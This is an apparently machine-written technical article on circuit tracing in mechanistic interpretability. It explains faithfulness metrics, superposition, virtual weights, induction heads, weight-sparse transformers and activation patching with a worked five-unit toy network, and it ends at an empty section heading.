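# Tracing circuits in trained neural networks: how methods find which internal units feed which

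## Units, connections and what it means to trace a circuit

Researchers trace circuits to find which parts of a trained neural network produce a given behaviour, and which of those parts feed which others. The behaviour is usually small, such as a language model completing a sentence with the right name or an image classifier recognising a dog's head. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's internal computation as well as its inputs and outputs.

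People need to trace circuits because of how they build networks. Engineers choose an architecture and a training procedure. Training then sets millions or billions of numbers, and nobody writes down what any of them is for. Anyone who has the network can look up every number, but still lacks a description short enough for a person to follow and accurate enough to predict what the network will do when someone changes it.

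### A network as a graph

A simple neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a nonlinear function to the total. The output is the neuron's activation. A common nonlinear function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The weights are fixed once training ends, but activations vary with the input.

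Drawing each neuron as a point and each weight as an arrow turns a network into a directed graph whose arrows all run from input towards output. Researchers also draw graphs whose points are larger parts, such as a channel in an image network (one neuron's computation repeated at every place in the image). A unit is anything treated as a single point in such a graph. An edge is a direct connection from one unit's output to another unit's input.

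The following network is small enough to compute by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, five units and one output, y:

- A = ReLU(x1), B = ReLU(x1), C = ReLU(x2)
- D = ReLU(2A + C − 2), E = ReLU(B)
- y = 3D + E

| x1, x2 | A | B | C | D | E | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

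On these four inputs, D is active only when both inputs are on, because its bias of −2 cancels anything less, and E passes B along. A and B have the same activation on every possible input, but A feeds D but not E, and B feeds E but not D. A method for finding circuits should recover that difference, though some methods cannot.

### The residual stream of a transformer

Most language models are transformers. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector is the start of the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer then adds to the stream twice, first the output of its attention heads and then the output of its MLP block. So at any depth, the stream equals the starting vector plus everything that earlier heads and MLP blocks have added.

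An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it multiplies the stream by three matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. For each query, the head computes dot products with the keys at that position and earlier ones, then applies the softmax function to turn them into weights that add up to one. It averages the values using these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream at the query's position.

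An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives its standard form as W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the stream, W₁ and W₂ are matrices, b₁ and b₂ are biases, and σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. The entries of σ's output are the block's neurons. W₂ then combines them into a vector the same size as the stream.

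In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe how heads and MLP blocks "read" from the stream by multiplying it with a matrix and "write" to it by addition. The stream itself does no processing, so a head in layer 2 can feed a head in layer 30 directly, with no unit in between. Multiplying the output matrix of the earlier unit by an input matrix of the later one gives what Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights, which describe how much of the earlier unit's output the later one reads. Edges in a transformer can therefore join units in any two layers, and their number grows quickly with depth.

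Transformers complicate tracing by rescaling the stream before each read, by a factor that depends on the input. Researchers usually treat this factor as a constant for a given input, so that the rescaled stream is still a sum of separate contributions. Tracing is also harder because many neurons share the stream. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, about a hundred times as many neurons have written into the stream as it has dimensions.

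### Circuits and the behaviours they explain

Researchers looked inside neural networks long before anyone spoke of circuits. The present programme dates from March 2020, when Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) put forward three claims in *Zoom In* that they called speculative. The first was that the basic elements of a network are features, which they defined as directions in the space of a layer's activations, often just single neurons. The second was that weights connect features into circuits, and that people can study both rigorously. The third was that similar features and circuits form in different networks, though they said they had only anecdotal evidence for this. They drew their examples from InceptionV1, an image classifier, and traced its circuits by hand from the weights.

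They argued for studying small pieces of a network partly because it is hard to make a true general statement about everything a large network does. A statement about a dozen neurons can be refuted more easily, because someone who understands the circuit should be able to predict how editing its weights will change what it does.

A circuit now commonly means a subgraph of units and edges that together compute, or are claimed to compute, one behaviour. The units vary in size. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) built theirs from whole attention heads in *Interpretability in the Wild*, and noted that this was coarser than the definition in *Zoom In*. Circuits also vary in the scope of the behaviour they explain. Barez and colleagues distinguish circuits that account for a capability across a dataset of similar inputs from those that account for the model's answer to one query, which may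 apply to little beyond that query.

Before tracing a circuit, a researcher has to express the behaviour as a number, called the behaviour metric. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, completes sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. An example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Their metric was the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name, in this case "Mary" minus "John". It averaged 3.56 over more than 100,000 sentences, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. Subtracting one logit from the other cancels anything that raises both equally, such as a general expectation that some name comes next.

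The metric is often used with a counterfactual input, which resembles the original but should lead to different behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) pairs "The parents", which calls for "are", with "The parent", which calls for "is". The choice of counterfactual can change the task. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for circuit-tracing methods, gives the example of replacing one of the two names in the Mary-and-John sentence with a random name. The model must then prefer the right name to a random one, and the units that do this may not be the ones that tell Mary from John.

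### Ablation and faithfulness

To check a proposed circuit, researchers switch off, or ablate, everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour remains. The simplest method sets each unit's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later units rely on an earlier unit's average output as they would on a bias, which makes zero an unusual input. They instead replaced the output with its average over a set of reference sentences containing three unrelated names. This average keeps information that all those sentences share, such as the fact that a certain position holds a name, but loses which name it is. A third method inserts the unit's value from a counterfactual input, so the unit only takes values it actually produces.

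With an ablation chosen, Mueller and colleagues define the faithfulness of a circuit as follows:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(∅)) / (m(full model) − m(∅))

Here m(circuit) is the behaviour metric when only the circuit is running, m(full model) is the metric for the intact network, and m(∅) is the metric when every unit is ablated. A value of 0 means the circuit does no better than the fully ablated network, and a value of 1 means it matches the full model.

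Consider the circuit A, C, D in the five-unit network, with y as the metric and x1 = x2 = 1 as the input. Setting B and E to zero leaves y = 3. The full network gives 4 and the fully ablated one gives 0, so the circuit's faithfulness is 3/4, or 0.75. The missing quarter is B's contribution to y through E.

The choice of ablation can affect the faithfulness score as much as the choice of circuit. Suppose the proposed circuit is D alone. Under zero ablation, D receives nothing from A and C, its bias holds it at 0, and the faithfulness is 0. If ablated units are instead set to their averages over the two inputs (1, 1) and (0, 0), which are all 0.5, the fully ablated network gives 3 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. With A and C at their averages, D computes ReLU(1 + 0.5 − 2) = 0, and y is 0.5. The faithfulness of the same circuit is then (0.5 − 2)/(4 − 2) = −0.75.

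Real circuits show the same sensitivity. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-examines the circuit of Wang and colleagues under different settings. Ablating edges instead of whole units consistently lowered the scores. But an edge-level version restricted to specific token positions, which was closest to what Wang and colleagues had proposed, had a median score well above 100%. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) gives results for sentences that lead readers to a wrong first parse. For the language model Pythia, the circuit for one type of sentence scored 0.20 and that for another scored 3.48.

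A score of 3.48 means that the circuit alone produces a much larger effect than the full network, not that the circuit is excellent. This can happen when the circuit leaves out units that work against the behaviour, such as the heads Wang and colleagues found that reliably lower the score of the right name. Mueller and colleagues trace some of the confusion to researchers using the same word for two different aims. Some want to find the units that help the model do the task, while others want to find every unit with a strong effect, including harmful ones. Under the second aim, a score far from 1 in either direction is a failure.

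Other papers define faithfulness as a distance, so lower is better. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) gives the absolute difference between the model's score and the circuit's as one example. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A faithfulness of 0.1 is close to perfect on some of these scales but very poor on the ratio above, so the number means little without the formula and ablation used to compute it.

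### Why single neurons are hard to read

A circuit of known units is only useful if someone can tell what the units respond to, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They looked for a subtle property that cats and cars share and concluded there was none. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons also make connections harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them represents 25 possible relations, and nobody can examine these one at a time. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites 2013 work, which predates the circuits programme, that found single neurons in vision models no easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons.

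The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction spread over many neurons. An n-dimensional space has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. Olah and colleagues saw apparent superposition between two layers of InceptionV1. One layer had a clean car detector, which combined windows above with wheels below, and the next layer spread the car signal over neurons that mainly detected dogs. Later layers can still separate cars from dogs as long as the two seldom appear together.

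Ideally, each neuron would stand for exactly one property of the input. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small ReLU networks on artificial data to see when this ideal fails to hold. When the properties in the data were dense, meaning that many were present at once, a network with two dimensions for five properties kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the properties were sparse, networks stored more of them than they had dimensions, but this caused interference that a nonlinear function had to filter out.

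It is still unclear how far this carries over to large language models. Barez and colleagues call superposition a hypothesis and give reasons for caution. Polysemantic neurons have been shown to arise even in networks with enough neurons for each feature to have its own, so finding them does not establish that superposition is the cause. Many researchers have nevertheless acted on the hypothesis by changing the unit they trace. They train a sparse dictionary, a second network that expresses a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a very large set, and trace circuits between these learned directions. In current work, "feature" mostly means one of these directions, which is active on few inputs.

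Arora and colleagues dispute that the change was necessary, at least for finding small circuits. On subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, about 200 MLP neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, so neurons did as well as learned features. They argue that earlier comparisons wrongly used the output of the MLP block, after its second matrix has mixed the neurons together. Using the activations before that matrix made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. Mueller and colleagues likewise found that features from sparse autoencoders, a common type of dictionary, did no better than plain neurons at locating a specific concept inside a model.

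These results weaken the case against using neurons as units but do not overturn it. Even when 200 neurons suffice for a behaviour, each one can be hard to label, and a small, faithful circuit can include polysemantic neurons. Arora and colleagues partly address the problem of polysemantic neurons. On questions about the capital of the state that contains a given city, they found small sets of neurons that encode single steps, such as the step from city to state, and changed the model's answer by altering them.

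### Working back from the output

Wang and colleagues wrote that they found it easiest to start at the logits and work back step by step. This is practical because the behaviour metric is measured at the output, so the researcher starts with one definite number to explain. A researcher who starts at the input can't tell which of the many things a network computes about a sentence will matter for the behaviour. In a transformer the last step is also the simplest, since the logits are the final residual stream multiplied by a matrix, and the stream is a sum. Apart from the rescaling, each head's direct contribution to the metric is one term in that sum.

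In the five-unit network at x1 = x2 = 1, D contributes 3 to the formula for y and E contributes 1. D depends on A and C, and E depends on B. Someone working backwards from y who cared only about the larger contribution could drop E immediately and never look at B. If they worked forwards from x1 instead, they would reach A and B first, see identical activations, and have no reason yet to prefer either.

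### Four kinds of evidence for a connection

The pair B and D is a good test of what counts as showing that one unit feeds another, because the two are known to have no edge between them.

The weights show that B does not feed D, since B does not occur in the formula for D. This holds for all inputs, which a recording of activity cannot establish. But a nonzero weight may do nothing on a given input. For example, A feeds D with a weight of 2, yet D stays at zero despite this connection when x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.

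In an intervention, researchers change a unit's activity and measure the effects. For example, setting B to zero when x1 = x2 = 1 leaves D at 1 but lowers y from 4 to 3 through E. Circuit researchers most often use patching, an intervention that copies activity from one run of the network into another. Interventions give direct evidence of cause and effect, but only for the inputs and replacement values tested.

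Attributions are scores for how much each unit or edge contributed to an output, computed without a separate intervention on each one. Credit passed back from y through D reaches A and C but not B. The scores take little enough compute to cover millions of units, but most methods get them by treating the network as simpler than it is. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced graphs of features in Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They treated these graphs as hypotheses and tested them with interventions in the original model.

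Co-activation is the record of which units are active together. Rule mining searches such records for regularities of the form "when these units are active, those usually are too". *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) ranked logic rules above every other type of explanation for explanatory power. Those rules explain a network's decisions, but a rule about co-activation need not. For example, if the record holds only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), B and D are always active together, so the rule "B, therefore D" has no exceptions. Adding the input (1, 0), which activates A and B but not D, breaks both that rule and "A, therefore D". A and B never differ, so further recording cannot reveal which of them feeds D.

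## Tracing by reading the weights

In the five-unit network, the weights show directly that A feeds D and B does not. A trained network is harder to read because nobody knows in advance what its units stand for. In the 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah said that researchers have to understand what the neurons respond to before they can make sense of the weights between them.

### Curves and cars in an image network

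Much of the early work concerned curve detectors, neurons in InceptionV1 that activate when a curve of a certain orientation crosses their part of the image. *Curve Detectors* (2020) explains the choice. Researchers widely agree that the first layer of an image network often contains edge detectors, and a curve is only slightly more complex than an edge. Artificial curves are also easy to generate, which helps researchers test claims about what the neurons respond to.

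InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so the connection between two channels is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. Olah and colleagues viewed these grids as images. The positive weights from an earlier, cruder curve detector to a later one of similar orientation lie along the curve. The weights between detectors of opposite orientation are mostly negative. The pattern rotates with the detector's orientation. So short pieces of curve that line up raise the later neuron's activation, and pieces that bend the other way lower it.

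The car detector responds to windows above wheels and has negative weights for parts in the wrong place. Windows in the lower part of its receptive field reduce its activation, as do wheels in the upper part. Car bodies increase it, most strongly near the bottom.

People can tell a plausible story about many such grids, so the curve account needed a stricter test. For *Curve Circuits* (2021), researchers built a network and set its weights by hand, using ideas they had taken from InceptionV1. They then showed synthetic curves to both networks. Across a range of radii and orientations, the hand-built neurons responded approximately as InceptionV1's did. This is good evidence that the algorithm they described can detect curves, since a badly wrong account would probably have produced a poor detector. The test doesn't show what else InceptionV1's neurons respond to in photographs.

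### Virtual weights, QK and OV

In a transformer, researchers read the virtual weights between units that communicate through the residual stream. If an earlier neuron adds its activation times a vector u to the stream, and a later neuron takes the dot product of the stream with a vector v, the virtual weight between them is v · u. The matrix product W₁W₂, with W₁ from the later MLP block and W₂ from the earlier one, gives the virtual weight for every pair of neurons across the two blocks.

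Attention heads need two such products. Let x_i be the stream at position i, and let W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O be the head's query, key, value and output matrices. Apart from a constant factor, the score that position i gives to position j is

(W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j

The softmax turns these scores into attention weights a_ij, and the head then adds Σ_j a_ij (W_O W_V) x_j to the stream at position i. The query and key matrices affect the result only through the product W_Qᵀ W_K, which Elhage and colleagues call the QK circuit. The QK circuit determines where the head attends, and the product W_O W_V, called the OV circuit, determines what the head moves from those positions to position i.

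In a one-layer model without MLP blocks, they extended both products to the vocabulary. Let W_E be the matrix that turns tokens into vectors and W_U the one that turns the residual stream into logits. The product W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E is a table of attention scores for every pair of tokens. The product W_U W_O W_V W_E shows how much attending to each token raises or lowers the logit of every next token.

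With these tables, a researcher can predict mistakes without running the model. For example, a head that helps complete the phrases "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" has a QK circuit that gives "keep" a high score from both "in" and "at", and an OV circuit that raises the logits of both "mind" and "bay" whenever the head attends to "keep". The head must also raise the logit of "bay" after "keep in", because what it moves from "keep" does not depend on the word it attends from.

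The tables still do not give the head's output on a particular sentence, because the softmax weighs each score against the scores of all the other available positions. The same pair of tokens can therefore get most of the attention in one sentence and almost none in another.

### The induction circuit

In a two-layer model, a head in the first layer can change what a head in the second attends to. Elhage and colleagues found such a circuit, again in a model without MLP blocks, that continues repeated sequences. After the tokens "blue car near blue", for example, continuing the repetition would give "car". The circuit needs a head in the first layer that attends to the previous token and an induction head in the second layer.

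| Position | Token | Information added by the first head | Induction head's score from position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blue | none about an earlier token | low |
| 2 | car | the previous token was "blue" | high |
| 3 | near | the previous token was "car" | low |
| 4 | blue | the previous token was "near" | low |

At position 4, the induction head forms its query from the current token, "blue". Its keys come from the information the first head added, so the best match is position 2, just after the earlier "blue". The head's OV circuit then copies the token at position 2, which raises the logit of "car".

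Each step is visible in the weights. Let QK₂ be the induction head's QK circuit and OV₁ the first head's OV circuit. The product W_Eᵀ QK₂ OV₁ W_E has one entry for each pairing of a current token with a token that came just before some earlier position. In an induction head, the large positive entries mostly pair a token with itself. The table for the induction head's own OV circuit has a similar pattern, because attending to a token raises that token's logit.

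Elhage and colleagues looked for connected heads by comparing the size of products such as QK₂ OV₁ with the sizes of the two matrices in each product. The clearest connections ran from a single previous-token head to the keys of several second-layer heads. The induction heads also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing common phrases doesn't help.

A later paper, *In-Context Learning and Induction Heads*, published in March 2022 in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, explores the hypothesis that these heads are the main mechanism by which language models learn from the text in their context. This hypothesis goes well beyond what the weights of a two-layer model can show. MLP blocks also limit the method, because the nonlinear function between their two matrices prevents the matrices from being multiplied together.

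### Large weights that do nothing

A weight gives the effect of one unit on another when the first is active and the second can respond, but it does not show how often that happens. Multiplying the weights along each path in the five-unit network gives 6 for the path from x1 through A and D to y, 3 for the path from x2 through C and D to y, and 1 for the path from x1 through B and E to y. Keeping only the two paths with the largest products reduces the network to y = 3D. With x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, this formula predicts 0, but the network outputs 1 through the path with the smallest product. If x2 were never on in real data, the path with a product of 6 would never affect the output.

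Superposition adds another problem. Suppose a network stores three features in two dimensions, as directions 120 degrees apart, and only has to pass each one on unchanged. Ideally, the virtual weights would be 1 from each feature to itself and 0 everywhere else. But the dot product of any two different directions is −0.5, so there are six more weights that the task doesn't need. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.

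Researchers trained a small network to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. When they trained a second network from a different random start, the useful weights were positive in both, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a harder version with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small weights would not separate the two kinds. The researchers described these results as preliminary and asked readers to have low confidence in them.

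Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found interference weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, trained on ordinary text and code. They replaced its MLP neurons with learned features and wrote out the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits, about 331 million in all. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" (as in "ACETYLCHOLINE") to any logit raised the logit for "utions", even though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data.

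They measured each weight in two ways. Its helpfulness is how much the model's loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces, rises when they remove the weight. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much it changes the output probabilities, whether for better or worse:

effectiveness = ½ × average over text of Var_p(a)

Here a is the list of amounts the weight adds to the logits, and Var_p is their variance, weighted by the model's output probabilities p. Raising the logit of a token with near-zero probability hardly changes this variance. The "utions" weight was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN".

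Large weights can also mislead when two paths cancel. One feature in the model was active mainly on newlines in code, yet its largest positive direct weights came from positions in the text. A second path, through attention, contributed almost exactly opposite amounts at each position, so the two paths together added a nearly constant amount. Negative weights from other whitespace tokens mattered more, since they kept the feature off where it would otherwise have been active. In other cases the raw weights were a good guide. For example, the largest weights of a feature for Chinese text raised the first bytes of Chinese characters.

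Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss), and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But removing 85% still leaves about 50 million of the 331 million virtual weights, far more weights than the original model had. In a random sample, 47.6% of weights were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues conclude that better filtering is unlikely to make the model readable and that researchers need better units than these features.

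### Training networks with few weights

An alternative is to prevent most of these connections from forming. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with nearly all weights equal to zero on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. They tightened this limit gradually, usually over the first half of training, until only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations at each point to be nonzero.

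They used 20 tasks to measure how readable the models were. Each task was a choice between two next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The circuit's units were single neurons, attention channels, and individual reads from and writes to the residual stream, and each nonzero weight was an edge.

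To prune the network, the researchers gave every unit an adjustable number and kept the units whose number was above a threshold. They fixed each removed unit at its average activation over the training data, and adjusted all the numbers together to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for each unit kept. A hard threshold has no useful gradient, so they used the gradient of a smooth curve instead. This step goes beyond reading weights because it finds the circuit by intervening on the network and optimising the result.

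At any given task loss, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with similar training loss. Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse test, ablating the circuit and leaving the rest of the network intact. Performance on the task collapsed, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

People could then read some of the circuits weight by weight. The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and 9 edges. The first MLP block produces one activation that is positive for either kind of opening quotation mark and another that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first activation as its key and the second as its value, so it finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The circuit's main components have only 41 edges in total, including these 9, so Gao and colleagues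 think a person might have found the circuit without choosing the task first.

In a circuit for nested lists, one head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, and a later head compares this average with a threshold to decide whether the list is nested. If this account is right, a very long list should dilute the average and cause the model to close a nested list with too few brackets. The full, unpruned model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence for the account than the circuit's small size, because the account correctly predicted behaviour outside the examples used to find the circuit.

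Models with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits but were worse at modeling language. Making the models wider improved both, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply dense matrices. The researchers do not expect to train a frontier model this way.

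Gao and colleagues therefore tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one with bridges, which are small learned maps between the two models' activations before each attention and MLP block. During training, they ran hybrids that switched from one model to the other partway through, and penalised outputs that differed from the dense model's. In one test, they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model from double to single and carried the change across the bridge, which steeply raised the dense model's probability of closing with a single mark. A similar edit for a task about colons had a weaker effect. Both tests used four-layer models, and they call the results preliminary.

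### Can pruning find a circuit that was not there?

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work on a corpus of simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits. But the same pruning worked on a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a man's name with "is" and a woman's name with "when". About 30 units were enough for over 95% accuracy on this task, compared with about 10 for choosing between "he" and "she". The model had never learned the nonsense task, so pruning must have assembled a solution from parts that did other things.

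Some units also changed their role. One separated questions from statements in the pruned network, but its activation did not distinguish them in the full network. In another test, Drori pruned a model 100 times on sentences with one male and one female name, where the task was to choose the pronoun for the first person. A circuit can do this by finding the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. When both names had the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it could not have been relying on the second method. Many of the pruned circuits did rely on it, and they failed on those sentences.

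Drori blames the pruning and draws no conclusion about sparse training. He also set removed units to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to averages. He says that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 units for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. His results therefore don't refute the circuits that Gao and colleagues traced by hand and also checked by other means, but they do undermine the comparison of circuit sizes, because a circuit may be smaller only because the pruning had more freedom to find one that the model doesn't use.

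### Testing weights one at a time

Pruning needs a task, and a weight may do something different on text outside that task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, instead studied when each weight matters across ordinary text. They set a weight to zero, found the places where the model's predictions changed most, and gave these to a language model. The language model then wrote short Python functions meant to pick out such places, such as by checking whether the current token is "import" or "from".

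To score a function f, they removed the weight everywhere except where f is true:

recovery = 1 − (L_f − L_0) / (L_removed − L_0)

L_0 is the loss of the intact model, L_removed is the loss without the weight, and L_f is the loss when the weight operates only where f is true. A weight passed if its best function was true in at most half of all places and recovered at least 75% of the effect, while the opposite function recovered at most 25%. These conditions rule out a function that is true almost everywhere. The strictest version required a reliably high average score on ten further samples of text.

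| Model | Passed on the text used to write the function | Passed on new text | Passed the strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages are for samples of nonzero MLP weights. Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture. Part of the gap exists because a single weight in a dense model usually has a tiny effect that is hard to tell from noise. The absolute rates also moved by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the functions, but the four models kept the same order. Even in the most readable model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test. Some may have failed because a short function of nearby tokens cannot express what they respond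 to. When a weight passes, the function describes when the weight matters but not what it computes.

### Sparse factors for an existing network

Most networks that people want to understand are already trained and dense. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates a dense weight matrix W by a product AB, where A and B are mostly zeros. Each column of A, paired with the matching row of B, is a new unit that connects a few inputs to a few outputs. If ten inputs feed the same ten outputs in fixed proportions, one unit replaces 100 weights with 20 edges.

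A and B are chosen to reproduce the outputs of W on a small sample of real activations, with a fixed limit on the number of nonzero entries. The circuit is found by ranking the new units by attribution and then testing the highest-ranked ones with two ablations, one that keeps only those units and one that removes only them.

Yan and colleagues applied this to single MLP matrices in GPT-2 small and in larger models up to Qwen3.5-27B. For the same loss before pruning, they report circuits with fewer active edges than those from transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to reproduce an MLP block's output. Their method also needed less than 1% of the data. Even with fewer edges, a person may not be able to say what a unit responds to. The circuit also describes AB, which only approximates W, and the approximation errors can build up across layers. When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48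 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, they fine-tuned the nonzero values to compensate, so the weights they traced no longer came from the original network alone.

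## Testing units and connections by changing their activity

To find out whether a unit or connection matters on a particular input, researchers change its activity while the network runs and measure the effect on the output. They mostly do this by patching, also called activation patching.

### Three runs and two directions

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes activation patching as three runs of the model. The original run uses an input such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the counterfactual run uses a similar one, such as "The Colosseum is in". In the patched run, the researcher reruns the model on one of these inputs but overwrites one unit's activity with its value from the other run. Later units then recompute their activity as usual.

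When the researcher restores original activity in the counterfactual run, the score for a unit is

effect = (m(patched) − m(counterfactual)) / (m(original) − m(counterfactual))

Here m is the behaviour metric, in this case the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". A score of 1 means restoring this one unit fully recovered the original behaviour, and 0 means it had no effect on m.

Researchers can copy a unit's activity in either direction between the original and counterfactual runs. Putting counterfactual activity into the original run tests whether the unit's original activity was necessary for the behaviour. Putting original activity into the counterfactual run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call the first test noising and the second denoising, and warn that neither result implies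 the other.

The five-unit network shows why. Let the original input be x1 = x2 = 1, which gives y = 4, and the counterfactual input be x1 = x2 = 0, which gives y = 0. Every unit is at 0 in the counterfactual run, so for this pair of inputs the necessity test is the same as zero ablation.

| Unit changed | y after setting it to zero in the original run | y after restoring it in the counterfactual run |
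|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 |
| A and C together | 1 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 3 |

Removing A lowers y by 3, and so does removing C. Removing both also lowers y by 3, because D is active only when both are present. The separate effects of A, B and C add up to 7, although y is only 4. The effect of removing a unit is therefore not its share of the output, and these experiments provide no way to divide the 3 between A and C.

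The sufficiency test gives the opposite error. Restoring A alone or C alone does nothing, so testing one unit at a time would miss both. If D needed only one of them, restoring either would be enough, and removing just one would change nothing.

Restoring D gives y = 3 even though A and C are still off. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a late unit can pass this test of sufficiency because its original activity already contains the results of everything before it. The test shows that D carries the information y needs, but not that D could have produced it without A and C.

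In real models, too, the effect of restoring several units together can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Earlier researchers had restored several neighbouring MLP blocks at once and concluded that the middle layers were central to recalling facts. Zhang and Nanda repeated this in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, with groups of 3, 5 and 10 blocks. The largest joint effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects of restoring each block separately. Restoring single blocks produced only a weak peak, so Zhang and Nanda advise attributing a joint effect to the whole group.

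### What to put in a unit's place

The replacement value also affects the result. The next table gives y for the original input x1 = x2 = 1 after replacing one unit's activity with zero, its average over the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), or its value on the counterfactual input (1, 0).

| Unit replaced | Zero | Average | Value on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |

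With zeros, A and C look equally important. With averages, A matters twice as much as C, because D receives A with a weight of 2. With the counterfactual (1, 0), A has no effect, because x1 is the same in both runs. This last result is correct if the question is only which units respond to switching off x2.

Counterfactual replacement finds only units whose activity differs between two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of replacing Angela Merkel with Joe Biden in a sentence about which country a person leads. The method can find units that distinguish the two people, but not those that recognise a political leader or prepare the model to name a country, because these have the same activity for both inputs.

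Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, found such a difference in GPT-2 small. They used sentences like "The organization estimates that 40-", which the model continued with a number 88.1% of the time. When they added random noise to the input of one attention head, the rate fell to 82.5%. When they gave the same head its input from a sentence with a different number, the rate stayed at 88.0%. They suggest that the head helps the model recognise that a number came before the hyphen, which affects whether the model continues with a number but not which number it chooses.

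Random noise, like zero, can put the network in a state that no real input produces. The effect may then be large because later units malfunction, even if the removed information was unimportant. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for studying models that score answers, includes zero ablation for cases with no counterfactual but gives this warning about it. A unit's average activity can also be a value that the unit never takes. Zhang and Nanda recommend counterfactual inputs wherever a suitable one exists.

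### Testing what a unit stands for

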